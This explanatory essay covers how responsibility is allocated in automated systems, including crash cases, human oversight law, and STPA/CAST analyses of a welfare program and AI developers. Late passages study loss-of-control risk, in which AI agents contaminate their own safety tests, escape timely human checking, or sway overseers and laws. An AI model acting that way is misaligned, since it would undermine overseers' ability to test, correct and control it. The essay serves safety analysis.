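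Criminal courts can convict companies. In September 2026 a Paris court convicted the airline Swiftair of involuntary homicide over a 2014 crash in the Sahel and fined it €225,000, according to France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026). The crash killed all 116 people on board, so no pilot survived to be prosecuted, and the conviction came more than twelve years later. In a civil case, a jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer, as one did over Tesla's Autopilot.

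Within days of the Tempe crash, before investigators had explained what the software did, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. This narrow view favoured the company. The public learned about the single driver, the unwatched recordings and the disabled brakes from the wider inquiry that followed, which also made the responsibilities of Uber and Arizona more specific. On this evidence, looking at the whole system did not obscure who had done what.

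Prosecutors still charged Vasquez ten months after the NTSB published its findings about Uber. Similarly, the Three Mile Island commission described a failing organisation but put the operators' errors near the front of its report. A systemic inquiry can supply evidence for blaming managers, but it cannot make prosecutors use that evidence. The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

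### Overseers with only one option

Elish describes how outsiders blame operators, but operators may see their own responsibility differently, particularly when a machine has made most of the decision. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 online participants to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each situation had six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had a failure to judge.

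Participants with a single option felt less morally responsible than those in any other group. The effect was large. The published test statistic implies that the number of options accounts for roughly 36% of the variation in how participants ranked. The one-option group also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. Participants with two, four or six options did not differ significantly from one another, which suggests that designers can remove dangerous options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a real choice remains. But accuracy improved only in the group with one option.

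These participants did not shift the responsibility they disowned to the developer, whose rating stayed about the same in every group. It is less clear whether they shifted any to the AI system, whose ratings differed between the one-option and six-option groups, although the researchers' summary treats them as unchanged. Faas and colleagues did not ask about the company that deployed the drone, so the study can't rule out that participants shifted some responsibility to it.

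The experiment does not test whether other people would have blamed the overseer, and the participants were novices with nothing at stake. But it suggests that a person who can only approve what the machine recommends may feel little responsibility for the result, and so have less reason to be careful, even though the employer and the public still treat that person as the one in charge.

### Human oversight as a place to park liability

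Lawmakers increasingly require a human overseer. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that such rules require a person to be present without ensuring that they can do the job, and so turn the overseer into a "liability sponge". Social workers who use predictive software are in this position. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the program and a tragedy follows, and for any discrimination that results if they follow it.

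Htin analyses the problem with the Learned Hand formula, which American courts often use to decide negligence. Someone is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a hospital buys a program because it detects tumours from patterns that no doctor can see, and then asks a doctor to check its results. No amount of effort would let the doctor verify them, so B is effectively infinite and the doctor is not negligent. The formula therefore protects overseers when oversight is impossible. Htin sees a danger that courts will instead reason from hindsight and assume that because harm occurred, somebody must have failed to take care.

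Htin would move the burden to people who can reduce the risk more cheaply. Companies that deploy AI would have to design the overseer's role around human limits and train staff on how the system fails. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume its developer negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised safety standard. Developers and deployers would both have to monitor the system in use and report failures. These duties are specific and assigned to particular parties, though a developer might satisfy the safety standard mostly with paperwork.

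Htin is less convincing on Tempe, where he presents Vasquez's distraction as an example of how attention naturally fades during passive monitoring. That explains why a driver's mind wanders twenty minutes into a drive, but not why a show was already playing when the car left the garage. Critics of system-level framings have a fair complaint here, because treating every lapse as a product of the system would excuse people who had a manageable job and chose not to do it.

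Another response is to remove the operator. Elish reports that Google's self-driving programme gave up on cars that hand over to a person in difficult moments because it decided it could not reasonably solve the problem. This removes the crumple zone, because there is no operator in the car to blame, but the software then has to be good enough to drive alone.

### From operators to users

Companies can shift blame to their customers in a similar way. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, point to the small notice under ChatGPT telling people to check important information, and to companion apps that remind users they are not talking to a person. They think these warnings are often sensible but leave users to deal with risks that the companies designed into their products. Amazon's "user error" explanation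 of the Kiro outage had much the same effect.

Maitra and colleagues go further and argue that blaming individuals draws attention away from companies and governments, because public attention is limited. Critics make the reverse charge against system-level framings. The evidence Maitra and colleagues use comes from research on climate change, where talk of personal carbon footprints competes with talk of policy, and it may not apply to AI. The NTSB examined a driver, a company and a state government in a single report, so scrutiny of an individual need not exclude institutions.

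They also accept that some users have duties, and that courts have rightly penalised lawyers for citing cases that an AI invented. A lawyer is trained and paid to look up cases. A teenager who has become attached to a companion app is much less able to judge the risk, and only the company can decide to check the user's age.

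## How does system safety assign responsibility?

Giving a company the duty to check its users' ages, because only the company can, is a small example of allocating responsibility. Engineers in system safety, a field that grew out of American missile and aircraft programmes in the 1950s, have a procedure for allocating safety duties across a whole organisation. Its best-known modern form, from Nancy Leveson, has three parts. STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a theory of why accidents happen, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for looking for hazards in advance, and CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is a method for analysing an accident afterwards.

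In an invented case, a welfare agency buys a program that scores benefit claims for signs of fraud. When a claim gets a high score, the program sends it to a caseworker for review and stops the payments two days later. The review takes ten days, so an honest claimant with a high score goes eight days without payment before anyone has decided whether the suspicion was right. This happens even though the program does what the agency ordered and the caseworkers meet their ten-day target.

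### Safety as a control problem

Engineers have traditionally tried to prevent accidents by preventing failures. They work out which part might break, then strengthen it, add a backup or put up a barrier. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) argues that this overlooks accidents in which every part works as designed. A standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, described in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024). The spacecraft's legs unfolded during its descent and vibrated, as engineers expected. Sensors in the feet picked up the vibration and briefly signalled a touchdown. The software then shut down the engines, as its specification required, and the lander hit the surface at about 50 miles per hour.

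In STAMP, a system is safe if its behaviour stays within limits that Leveson calls safety constraints. For example, the lander's engines had to keep running until it reached the ground. Accidents happen when the controls are too weak to enforce these constraints. Leveson uses "control" broadly, to include a physical barrier, a maintenance procedure, a law or a person's self-interest. A manager can exercise control by setting objectives and letting other people choose how to meet them, but still has to find out whether they are succeeding.

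The basic unit is a control loop. A controller, which may be a person, a team, an organisation or a program, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller uses the feedback to update its process model, which is its picture of the process's current state and how that state can change. A thermostat's model may contain little more than the current and desired temperatures, while an air traffic controller needs a far more complicated model.

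These loops form a hierarchy called the safety control structure. In Leveson's general version, the legislature is at the top, followed by regulators, courts, insurers and unions, then company management, then project and operations managers, and finally the operators, software and machinery. Laws, budgets and instructions go down the hierarchy, and inspection results, incident reports and whistleblowers' complaints go up. One branch covers developing a product and another covers operating it. The two have to communicate because a manufacturer's safety analysis depends on assumptions about use that only the operator can check.

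Leveson sets out part of this structure for drinking water in Ontario, where every level helps keep the water clean but has a different job. The federal government has to establish a public health system and ensure that it works. The province must set up regulators, fund them and check on them. The local utility must add enough chlorine, measure how much remains in the water, and act if it finds signs of contamination.

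She would prefer companies to take responsibility, because they directly control design and operations, with government stepping in when they are unwilling or unable. In aviation, for example, manufacturers do most of the work of making aircraft safe, and the regulator oversees them.

STAMP also accounts for the critics' main worry, that responsibility becomes diffuse. Leveson lists "unassigned responsibility for safety" as one way control can be inadequate at any level of the hierarchy. Leveson's 2026 overview, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, includes diffusion of responsibility and authority among the causes of the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. An analyst who finds that nobody is responsible for a safety problem should therefore treat that finding as a defect to repair, rather than end the analysis there.

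### What a controller needs

A controller has to meet four conditions to control anything. Thomas credits them to the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby:

- **Goal:** it has an objective, such as keeping a temperature below some limit.
- **Action:** it can affect the state of the process. Thomas also puts this as having "appropriate authority and control" to achieve the goal.
- **Model:** it has a picture of the process and of how the process can change.
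- **Observability:** it can find out what state the process is in.

The agency's fraud program meets the action condition, because it can stop anyone's payments, but it falls short on the others. Its only goal is to stop suspicious payments, and that goal doesn't include keeping honest people paid. Its model contains a score and the number of days since the flag, but not whether a caseworker has decided the claim, and it doesn't receive that information from the caseworkers' system. Thomas attributes accidents to violations of these conditions, and this program violates them every time it stops a payment that nobody has reviewed.

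Leveson's overview applies three management terms to the control loop. The controller has responsibility, its authority consists of the commands it can give, and feedback provides at least part of accountability. Bovens's notion of accountability is more demanding, because it requires a forum with the power to judge. A monthly report on stopped payments would show the agency head what is happening, but it wouldn't give a claimant anyone to complain to.

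### From a loss to a named duty

STPA has four steps, which Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in a handbook for practitioners.

**Defining the purpose.** The people with a stake in the system first say which losses they want to prevent. In the welfare case, claimants could be unable to pay for food or rent, and the public could lose money to fraud. The analysts then identify hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss under some set of worst-case conditions outside the system. The main hazard is that an eligible claimant goes without payment. The agency cannot control whether that person has savings or a patient landlord, so the analysts assume the claimant has neither.

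The handbook warns against confusing a hazard with one of its causes, such as a failed brake. This is good advice for AI systems too. If the agency's team listed "the model wrongly flags an honest claimant" as the hazard, it would probably spend its time improving the model. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but each one would still cost somebody eight days' money.

Reversing the hazard gives the first system-level constraint, that eligible claimants must keep receiving their payments. If a payment is wrongly stopped, a second constraint requires the agency to notice and restore it quickly. Fraud is also a listed loss, so a third constraint is that the agency must not keep paying ineligible people. This conflicts with the first constraint while a claim is under review. Stakeholders can rank the losses, but STPA does not supply the ranking, which in a welfare system is a political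 decision.

The analysts next model the control structure by drawing the controllers, their commands and their feedback. Leveson and Thomas have engineers turn the constraints into responsibilities by working out what each controller must do so that, together, the controllers enforce the constraints. In the handbook's main example, an aircraft has to slow down soon enough after landing. The automatic brake unit is responsible for applying the brakes on landing. The crew is responsible for deciding when braking is needed, for monitoring the unit, and for disabling it and braking by hand if it malfunctions. The analysts label each responsibility with the constraint it serves.

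The duties then determine what else the design must include. If the crew has to disable a faulty brake unit, the pilots need a switch to do it and some indication that the unit is faulty. The same reasoning gives the following allocation for the welfare agency.

| Controller | Duty | Means | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Decide when the agency may stop a payment, and fund enough reviewers to follow that rule | Regulations and budget | How many eligible people lose payments, and for how long |
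| Agency head | Act when reviews take longer than the delay before payments stop | Staffing, and the power to suspend the program | Current review times, shown beside the delay |
| Product owner | Ensure that the program cannot stop a payment while a review is open | Configuration and approval of new versions | The review status of every flagged claim |
| Caseworker | Decide claims on the evidence, restore wrongly stopped payments and report backlogs | A decision on each claim, and a way to hold or restore payment | The evidence, what the score means, and the date payment will stop |
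| Vendor | Tell the agency how often the scores are wrong and for whom, and supply a way to hold a stop | Software design, documentation and updates | Caseworkers' decisions on flagged claims |

The handbook then has analysts check the list of responsibilities for conflicts and gaps. It notes that responsibility can diffuse when two controllers act on the same process in parallel, because each may assume that the other is dealing with a problem. A chain of command makes their different duties clearer but can slow the response. Parallel control may still be better in an emergency, for example when several operators can each abort a dangerous operation without asking permission.

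Leveson's accident cases suggest that gaps in responsibility are common between departments. At one iron and steel plant, a signal that told transport workers about the state of a blast furnace stopped working. It stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to fix it. A Milstar military satellite was lost because of a typing error in data loaded into its launch vehicle's software. Each of the several groups involved in testing assumed that another had tested the software with the actual data, but nobody had.

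Control is similarly divided at the welfare agency, where the product owner controls the two-day delay and the agency head controls how many people review claims. Both can make reasonable choices that together harm people, so in the table the agency head is responsible for watching both numbers. Someone else could have this duty if they had the authority to change at least one of the two numbers.

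An unsafe control action is a command, or the absence of one, that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas hold that there are exactly four types.

| Type | Aircraft brakes | Welfare payments |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires | The brake unit does not brake after landing | A caseworker finds a claimant eligible but does not restore payment |
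| The controller gives an unsafe command | The unit brakes during a normal takeoff | The program stops an eligible claimant's payment while the claim awaits review |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The unit brakes too long after touchdown | A caseworker restores payment after the rent is due |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The unit stops braking before the aircraft has slowed enough | The stop remains in force after a caseworker has cleared the claimant |

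Whether stopping a payment is unsafe depends on the context. It is unsafe while an eligible claimant is waiting for a decision. Reversing that description gives a rule for a particular controller, the program, which must not stop a payment while the claim awaits review. Because a program cannot be held accountable, the product owner is responsible for making sure it follows the rule.

STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts write down unsafe actions even if a safeguard already exists. The agency might object that claimants can phone a helpline, and perhaps most would get their money back that way, but the analysis has to cover a claimant who never gets through.

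**Identifying loss scenarios.** The last step is to explain how an unsafe action could occur, or how a safe one could fail to take effect. Suppose reviews took one day when the product owner chose the two-day delay, but a hiring freeze later stretched them to ten days and nobody changed the delay. Leveson calls this "asynchronous evolution", a term she takes from the psychologist Jacques Leplat. It means that one part of a system changes and another part that depends on it does not. One of her examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost shortly after launch because it flew a different path from Ariane 4 but used the older rocket's guidance software unchanged.

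In a different scenario, a caseworker correctly clears the claimant on day ten, but the payment system processes restorations only once a week. Improving the fraud model would not help in either scenario. An alert when review times exceed the delay would catch the mismatch, and daily processing would mostly fix the late restorations.

Some evidence suggests that STPA finds hazards that older methods miss. Leveson's overview describes a comparison at a fertiliser plant between STPA and HAZOP, which the process industry has used for about 60 years. Both teams were experienced, and neither knew that the plant had since had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team produced 436 recommended actions but missed a valve problem that contributed to the fire. The STPA team found it with fewer than half as many people and in less than half the time. The comparison covers only one plant, and Leveson says that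 few scientific comparisons exist. John Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, also appears to have been one of the researchers. The comparison did not test whether people carry out the duties an analysis gives them.

### What investigators ask after a loss

Investigators who use CAST start from the same kind of control structure. They establish what happened physically and then work upwards, level by level. For each controller, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, they record its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the circumstances, and the mistakes in its picture of the situation. When the controller is a person, they also try to explain why the action made sense at the time. The aim is to prevent another accident rather than to assign blame.

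The course's main example is Comair Flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The runway was too short. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot and human factors expert, analysed ten controllers, from the crew up to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

The pilots were responsible for taxiing to the correct runway. They went to runway 26, believing it was runway 22, and did not check their compass heading against the runway. They also chatted for 40 seconds despite a rule against unrelated conversation. It was dark, they were short of sleep, the two runways looked similar from where they were, and their chart did not show that construction had changed the taxi route.

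Other controllers had contributed to that false belief or failed to correct it:

- Comair had received a fax from the airport about the change but did not include it in the crew's flight papers. It also had no procedure for confirming the runway by compass.
- The airport authority put up only minimal signs, because it believed that complying with FAA guidelines made the airport safe enough.
- The controller in the tower, also short of sleep, was doing two jobs at once and cleared the aircraft for takeoff while it was waiting at the wrong runway.
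- Senior air traffic managers had said that two people should do those jobs, but only verbally, and did not check whether local managers complied.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's failure to use the available cues and to confirm the runway. It listed the pilots' conversation and the FAA's failure to require specific permission for each runway crossing as contributing factors. Nelson's analysis includes all the crew's lapses, so it does not excuse the crew by omission. It also identifies specific failings by other people, many of which could be fixed without waiting for pilots to become more attentive.

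However, the analysis does not rank these factors, so a reader cannot tell whether the missing compass procedure mattered more than the understaffed tower. That hardly matters for preventing the next accident, because the airline can write the procedure and the air traffic managers can staff the tower properly. But a court dividing compensation between the airline and the government would need some way to weigh the factors.

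Suppose the fraud program flags an honest claimant and she misses her rent. An investigator could find that the product owner chose a delay that was longer than reviews took at the time, and afterwards saw only figures for money saved. The agency head accepted slower reviews because of the hiring freeze, and did not know that the program could stop payments before a review was finished. The caseworkers took claims in order of arrival because they thought payments continued until they decided. The vendor supplied the setting its customer ordered. The minister received figures on suspected fraud, but none on people whose payments the agency later restored.

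These explanations are all believable, but none shows that the decision was good. The minister's is the weakest, because anyone who introduces a program to stop payments can foresee that it will sometimes stop the wrong ones, and can ask how often. Knowing why an action made sense to someone helps in choosing a remedy, which here is to change the information the minister receives. It doesn't settle whether the minister should have asked sooner.

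### Emergence does not remove duties

System safety leaves less room for evading responsibility than the word "emergent" suggests. The welfare agency's two-day delay creates an emergent hazard in Leveson's sense, because inspecting the program alone could not show whether the delay is safe. The delay is harmless if reviews take one day and harmful if they take ten.

The parts of a system can still have duties of their own. Leveson illustrates this with a chemical reactor. The safety requirement is that the temperature of the whole reactor stay below a certain level. The designers decide to cool it with water, so water must flow whenever the catalyst does. If they use software to operate the valves, the software must keep the water valve open while the catalyst valve is open. This last rule is justified only by facts about the whole reactor, but it is a definite rule for one component, and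 a programmer can test it.

The critics' conclusion therefore does not follow logically, but an organisation can still call safety a property of the whole system without assigning specific responsibilities. It might publish a diagram with arrows between the ministry, the agency and the vendor that doesn't show who must act when reviews fall behind. The criticism would be fair in that case, and the diagram would be unfinished by the handbook's standards.

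The four conditions for control can also serve as a test of whether responsibility is allocated fairly. Leveson and Thomas present them as requirements for effective control, but it is hard to see how somebody could owe a duty they have no means of carrying out. Suppose the agency responded to the missed rent by making caseworkers responsible for preventing wrongful stops. The caseworkers would have a goal, but if they had no button to hold a payment and no list of the payments about to stop, they would fail the action and observability conditions, and the agency would have created a moral crumple zone. The agency could give them the button and the list, or leave the duty with the product owner, who can change the program.

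Leveson's overview reports that before the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, managers seemed to rely on operators to notice anything strange during a restart and stop the process. The operators had no training in starting up the plant. Their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, and they expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart. They shared the designers' belief that the two substances in the reactor could not react. The operators had switches to shut the process down, but they lacked the model of the process and the observations that would have told them when to use the switches.

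Lack of information is a better excuse for some controllers than for others. The Moerdijk operators could not redesign their displays or order new tests of the catalyst. Shell's management could have done both, and the changed catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites. Under STAMP, setting up feedback is part of a manager's job, so a manager who lacks it may already have neglected a duty. This fits Thompson's view that ignorance excuses people only if it was not negligent. In the welfare case, the caseworker who never saw the stop dates has a good excuse, but the agency head who never asked for them has a poor one.

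Meeting the conditions also does not settle how much blame someone deserves. Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe, had a goal, a brake pedal, some training and a view of the road, so her duty nominally passes the test, but Uber had made it harder by leaving her alone in the car for long, uneventful drives. The doctor in Htin's example, who must check a tumour detector's results without being able to see the patterns it uses, fails the test completely. If nobody can meet all four conditions for a duty, the designers have to change the system until somebody can, or the organisation should not run it.

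An analyst also has limited power over the people in the upper boxes. Engineers can assign duties to a brake unit, and an agency head can assign them to a product owner. The vendor is bound only by its contract and the law, so the agency would have to write the duty to report errors into the contract. Nobody in the agency can assign a duty to the minister. The analysis can show that the review budget is a safety control and that the minister sets it, but only a legislature, a court or the voters can make the minister answer for it.

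## What has control-structure analysis found in AI systems?

Researchers have only recently begun to draw control structures for AI systems, and most of their studies demonstrate the method rather than audit a particular organisation. If the method assigns people specific duties, it should at least be able to show where an AI developer has left a duty unassigned.

### Tasks without an owner at an AI developer

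In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps at a frontier developer, a company that builds the most advanced models. Such companies use their own AI agents to write code and do research. The researchers focused on cases where people can no longer check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

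They used STECA, a method related to STPA for analyzing systems that so far exist only as a written description of how they should operate. AI developers do not publish such descriptions, so the researchers wrote one for a generic company, combining the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with risk reports and laws in California and the EU. From this description they modeled 21 control relationships, recording for each who acts, what they do, what they act on and how they learn the result. If the documents did not cover a governance matter, the researchers recorded a gap instead of guessing.

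The control-structure analysis found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents are fairly detailed about technical safeguards, such as access controls and code review, but much less detailed about who sets policy and who coordinates the teams. Four tasks had no named owner.

| Task | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Looking after access policy | Deciding which sensitive systems the AI may use, and revising this as its access grows |
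| Assessing catastrophic risk | Judging the risk from the company's internal use of its models, and writing quarterly summaries |
| Pausing or restricting a model | Stopping or limiting its use, or falling back to a weaker trusted model or to people |
| Reporting incidents | Telling the regulator within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent |

For every task except incident reporting, the documents also omit how the person doing it would learn that it needed doing. California's SB 53 makes the developer legally responsible for the risk assessments, summaries and incident reports, so the state knows which company to pursue. But an outsider cannot tell whether anyone inside the company has been assigned this work.

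The technical safeguards have a similar problem. The documents describe safeguards such as a list of commands that an agent may run without approval and isolated environments that limit what it can reach, but not who writes or updates the policies these enforce. Because code reviewers judge one change at a time, small exceptions could add up to a much looser policy that nobody chose.

Carlucci and colleagues also report that an executive in charge of safety can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but that no named person can reduce its use. The second claim seems overstated, because in their own table the same executive can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The narrower gap is that no named person can pause a model already in use when confidence in it falls. That is still a serious omission, because an employee who sees a problem at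 night needs to know whom to call.

In a separate STPA of the same generic company, the researchers list diffusion of responsibility as a reason a safety team might fail to stop a harmful agent. The team might assume that someone else in the hierarchy is dealing with it. A language model drafted the roughly 250 scenarios behind this list and the researchers checked them, so this is a plausible failure rather than an observed one.

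### Gaps between teams

People who work on AI risk describe similar uncertainty about their own jobs. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners who managed or studied the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. One product manager did not know whether the research team or the managers of the products should check that the datasets used to stress-test products were representative. An ethics analyst said the team assessing a component may lack the "decision-making power" to act on what it finds. A program manager described teams deciding for themselves what was fair enough, and asked, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?"

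None of the interviewees had expertise in safety engineering or had ever used STPA, which the interviewers introduced in about five minutes. On first impression, they liked its structure. One thought drawing a control structure would usefully limit the analysis, because people otherwise keep adding to the list of places a risk might come from.

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) later applied STPA to text-to-image models and compared it with Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an older method for finding how each step of a process could go wrong. They applied both methods at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with safety filters, and an artist's use of the finished product. Using STPA, they identified 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions at these stages, respectively.

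Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. STPA also revealed problems between teams. The staff who set ethical and legal requirements for the data might deliver them too late for the product team to use. At the second stage, the product team tuned the image model without seeing results from the filters that the other team had designed. Both problems have fairly obvious remedies, an earlier deadline and a shared report, and a manager could assign each to a particular person.

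The same researcher led all the analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, which weakens the comparison. Rismani and colleagues also reconstructed the control structures from interviews, workshops and published material, so their findings do not show that any particular company had these problems.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) make the strongest claim about accountability. In *From Silos to Systems*, a study of three medical and creative systems, they adapted STPA for AI and argued that it can create a traceable chain between a harm and the people able to prevent it. One of their cases is a program under development in the Netherlands that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis. If a doctor misdiagnoses a baby after a misleading alert, the cause might be missing training data, because the people who collected the data and those who built the model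 did not talk to each other. The model might also have been trained poorly, or the doctor might have misunderstood the alert, and several of these can be true at once. Each cause involves different people and needs a different fix.

The analysts also had to ask whether the doctor was free to ignore the alert. If so, the program is giving advice, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on alerts, the program effectively controls the doctor, however it is labeled. A hospital with such a rule would have a weak case for blaming a doctor who followed a false alarm, so asking this helps to identify a possible moral crumple zone before anyone is hurt.

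Rismani and colleagues think this kind of tracing could support a "division of accountability", in which particular roles answer for keeping particular parts of a system safe. The misdiagnosis they worked through was hypothetical, and they did not use the method to investigate a real case. *The role of the STAMP model in the emergence of AI perils* (Chatzimichailidou, Dokas and Guo, 2024) proposes tools based on STAMP that would attribute an AI system's decisions to specific organisations, but this workshop presentation describes a plan and reports no results.

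### A welfare program in a Dutch city

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a real and much milder counterpart to the invented welfare agency whose program stopped payments. A Dutch city uses a program called Avola to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. Avola applies written legal rules and does not learn from data, and the caseworker makes the final decision. The city describes Avola in its public algorithm register.

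The researchers drew a first map of Avola's control structure, mostly from the register, and asked six people to correct it. Two worked for the city, two for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the city, and two for civil society organisations. The researchers combined the six annotated maps and used the result for an STPA.

Several of the problems they found concern what happens after a mistake. A complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city's completed assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights contained no error rate. When asked how the city measured errors, staff had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". If the city also handles complaints one at a time, nobody may notice that an error keeps recurring, so nobody will ask the supplier to correct it.

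Outsiders would have trouble noticing it too. The register records only that the city carried out its risk assessments, not the results or who took part. An ombudsman who obtained the rights assessment would learn that someone ran "legal tests" before the program went into use, but not what the tests covered. A civil society group that wanted to sue might have no evidence about performance even after a freedom of information request.

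Unlike many control diagrams, this analysis includes a forum that can question the people in charge. It also points to specific duties, such as counting errors and publishing the assessments. De Troya and colleagues found no evidence of rights violations in the document they read, and their accounts of wrongly denied benefits are scenarios. The study therefore shows that a citizen wrongly denied benefits would struggle to prove it, but not that this has happened.

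The ombudsman's staff added the least to the map and doubted that it suited their work. One said that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on it. A map can help an ombudsman find the right department, but it shows little about what a family did for money while waiting. City staff explained that the aldermen, local politicians who decide whether to approve such systems, had commissioned both Avola and the register. The politicians who have the most to explain therefore have some influence over what the public can see, and the researchers accept that politics shapes what people put on the map.

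### How much depends on the analyst

Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They see this as normal for such methods, which let others inspect an analyst's judgements but do not remove them. The disagreement can be useful for prevention, because an organisation can ask several analysts to work separately and then merge their lists of hazards.

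Accountability is harder to assign when analysts draw different control structures for the same system. Suppose one analyst assigns the duty to check a dataset to the research lead and another assigns it to the product manager. Neither person has neglected that duty until their employer chooses one of the diagrams and tells them who is responsible.

A company can also draw its own control structure in a way that suits it. Rismani and colleagues warn that analysts can leave out social factors, since including them is optional. The control structure in the STPA of the generic developer has only three controllers: a safety team, a software engineer and the AI agent. The researchers simplified it to keep the analysis manageable, and their governance model does include the safety executive. But a company could make the same simplification to avoid examining its executives.

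Carlucci and colleagues found no named owner for four tasks in the public documents they pooled from several companies. They do not claim that the tasks lack owners in practice, because a developer may have assigned them without saying so. Any one company's documents may also have more gaps than the pooled set. The findings are a good reason to ask developers for more disclosure, but they are not evidence that a developer was negligent. A company could address many of them by publishing which role is responsible for each task.

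Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary of their analysis at the company. They recognised that the gravest harms, such as deaths or a loss of control over critical infrastructure, fall on society, but thought that mixing the two levels would make the analysis "too diffuse to generate actionable requirements". This supports part of the critics' case, because even people who favour system-level analysis find that it stops being a useful guide to action if the system is too large.

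A drawback of the narrower boundary is that the analysis covers harm to the public only indirectly. The six losses that the researchers set out to prevent are all the developer's, and include lost revenue, reputation and intellectual property as well as lost control over its own code. Covering the public's losses directly would take a second analysis with those losses at the top. A regulator could do this, which would fit Leveson's idea of a hierarchy.

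The Avola study suggests that a wide map can still be useful. Its map extended up to the Dutch Senate, and the researchers still found that one city's paperwork lacked an error rate. But most of the specific gaps were close to the program, which had a single purpose. General-purpose models are harder to analyse, and the practitioners whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed doubted that STPA would work for a system with many uses or none yet defined. In their later study of three systems, Rismani and colleagues decided that "use of the demo" was too vague a boundary for an image generator, so they analysed its use in making a storyboard for a video. This made the hazards controllable, but other uses would need their own analysis.

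The method also cannot settle whether a system should exist. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. STPA might make it slightly safer, but would not resolve objections to automating that judgement at all.

### Duties that nobody enforces

Assigning a duty has little effect if neglecting it has no consequences. In the interviews by Rismani and colleagues, practitioners said that companies reward product teams for launches and that ethical review slows launches. In some companies, review was optional. A diagram that makes an analyst responsible for checking a dataset will not change much if the launch date leaves no time for the check. STPA can identify the lack of time as a flaw in the control structure, but the findings go to the managers who set the date.

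Outside enforcement can be weak even when the duties are clear. Chatzimichailidou and colleagues cite the Hackitt report, a 2018 review of building safety in Britain, which found that regulators often did not take enforcement action when necessary. When they did, the penalties were too small to deter anyone. This fits STAMP's category of inadequate control by the regulator, but a legislature would still have to raise the fines.

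The speed of AI development makes this harder. Leveson notes that safety standards can take years to change, and that a common response is to delegate responsibility to lower levels, which get information sooner. For AI, the lower level is the developer, which knows most about its models but has a commercial interest in interpreting its duties narrowly. Carlucci and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in which developers regularly publish summary figures, such as the number of exceptions they have allowed to their access rules, and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. The auditor could then question a policy that was slowly loosening before an accident happened, though this would help only if someone had the power to act on the answer.

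A control structure also assumes that influence runs mostly downwards, from legislators and managers to the machine. Unlike an aircraft's brakes, a capable AI system could affect every level above it, for example by shaping public debate about the laws that govern it. It could also replace employees who might have noticed and reported a problem. Analysts can add these influences to the diagram, but the people who oversee the AI may still depend on it for information, which would leave one of the basic conditions for control unmet.

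If agents write much of a company's code, they will probably also write some of the tests that engineers later use to judge them, even without any hostile intention. Carlucci and colleagues count this among their eight hazards, and derive the rule that safety tests must stay independent of the AI under test. If the AI has influenced a test, they write, "the system must detect the contamination". By the STPA handbook's standards, this requirement is incomplete until a specific controller is responsible for detecting the contamination.

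## Does looking at the whole system stall action?

A broad analysis can go unused because nobody has the job of acting on it. Critics of system-level framings suspect a more general problem, which is that once a whole system is at fault, no single change looks worth making. The strongest argument for this view comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who concluded after the Three Mile Island accident that some technologies will have accidents however carefully people run them. He called these accidents "normal".

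### Perrow's argument and the engineers' reply

Perrow's normal accident theory, from his 1984 book, rests on two properties of a system. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly affects others, so there is little time to recover. When a system has both properties, small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before operators work out what is happening.

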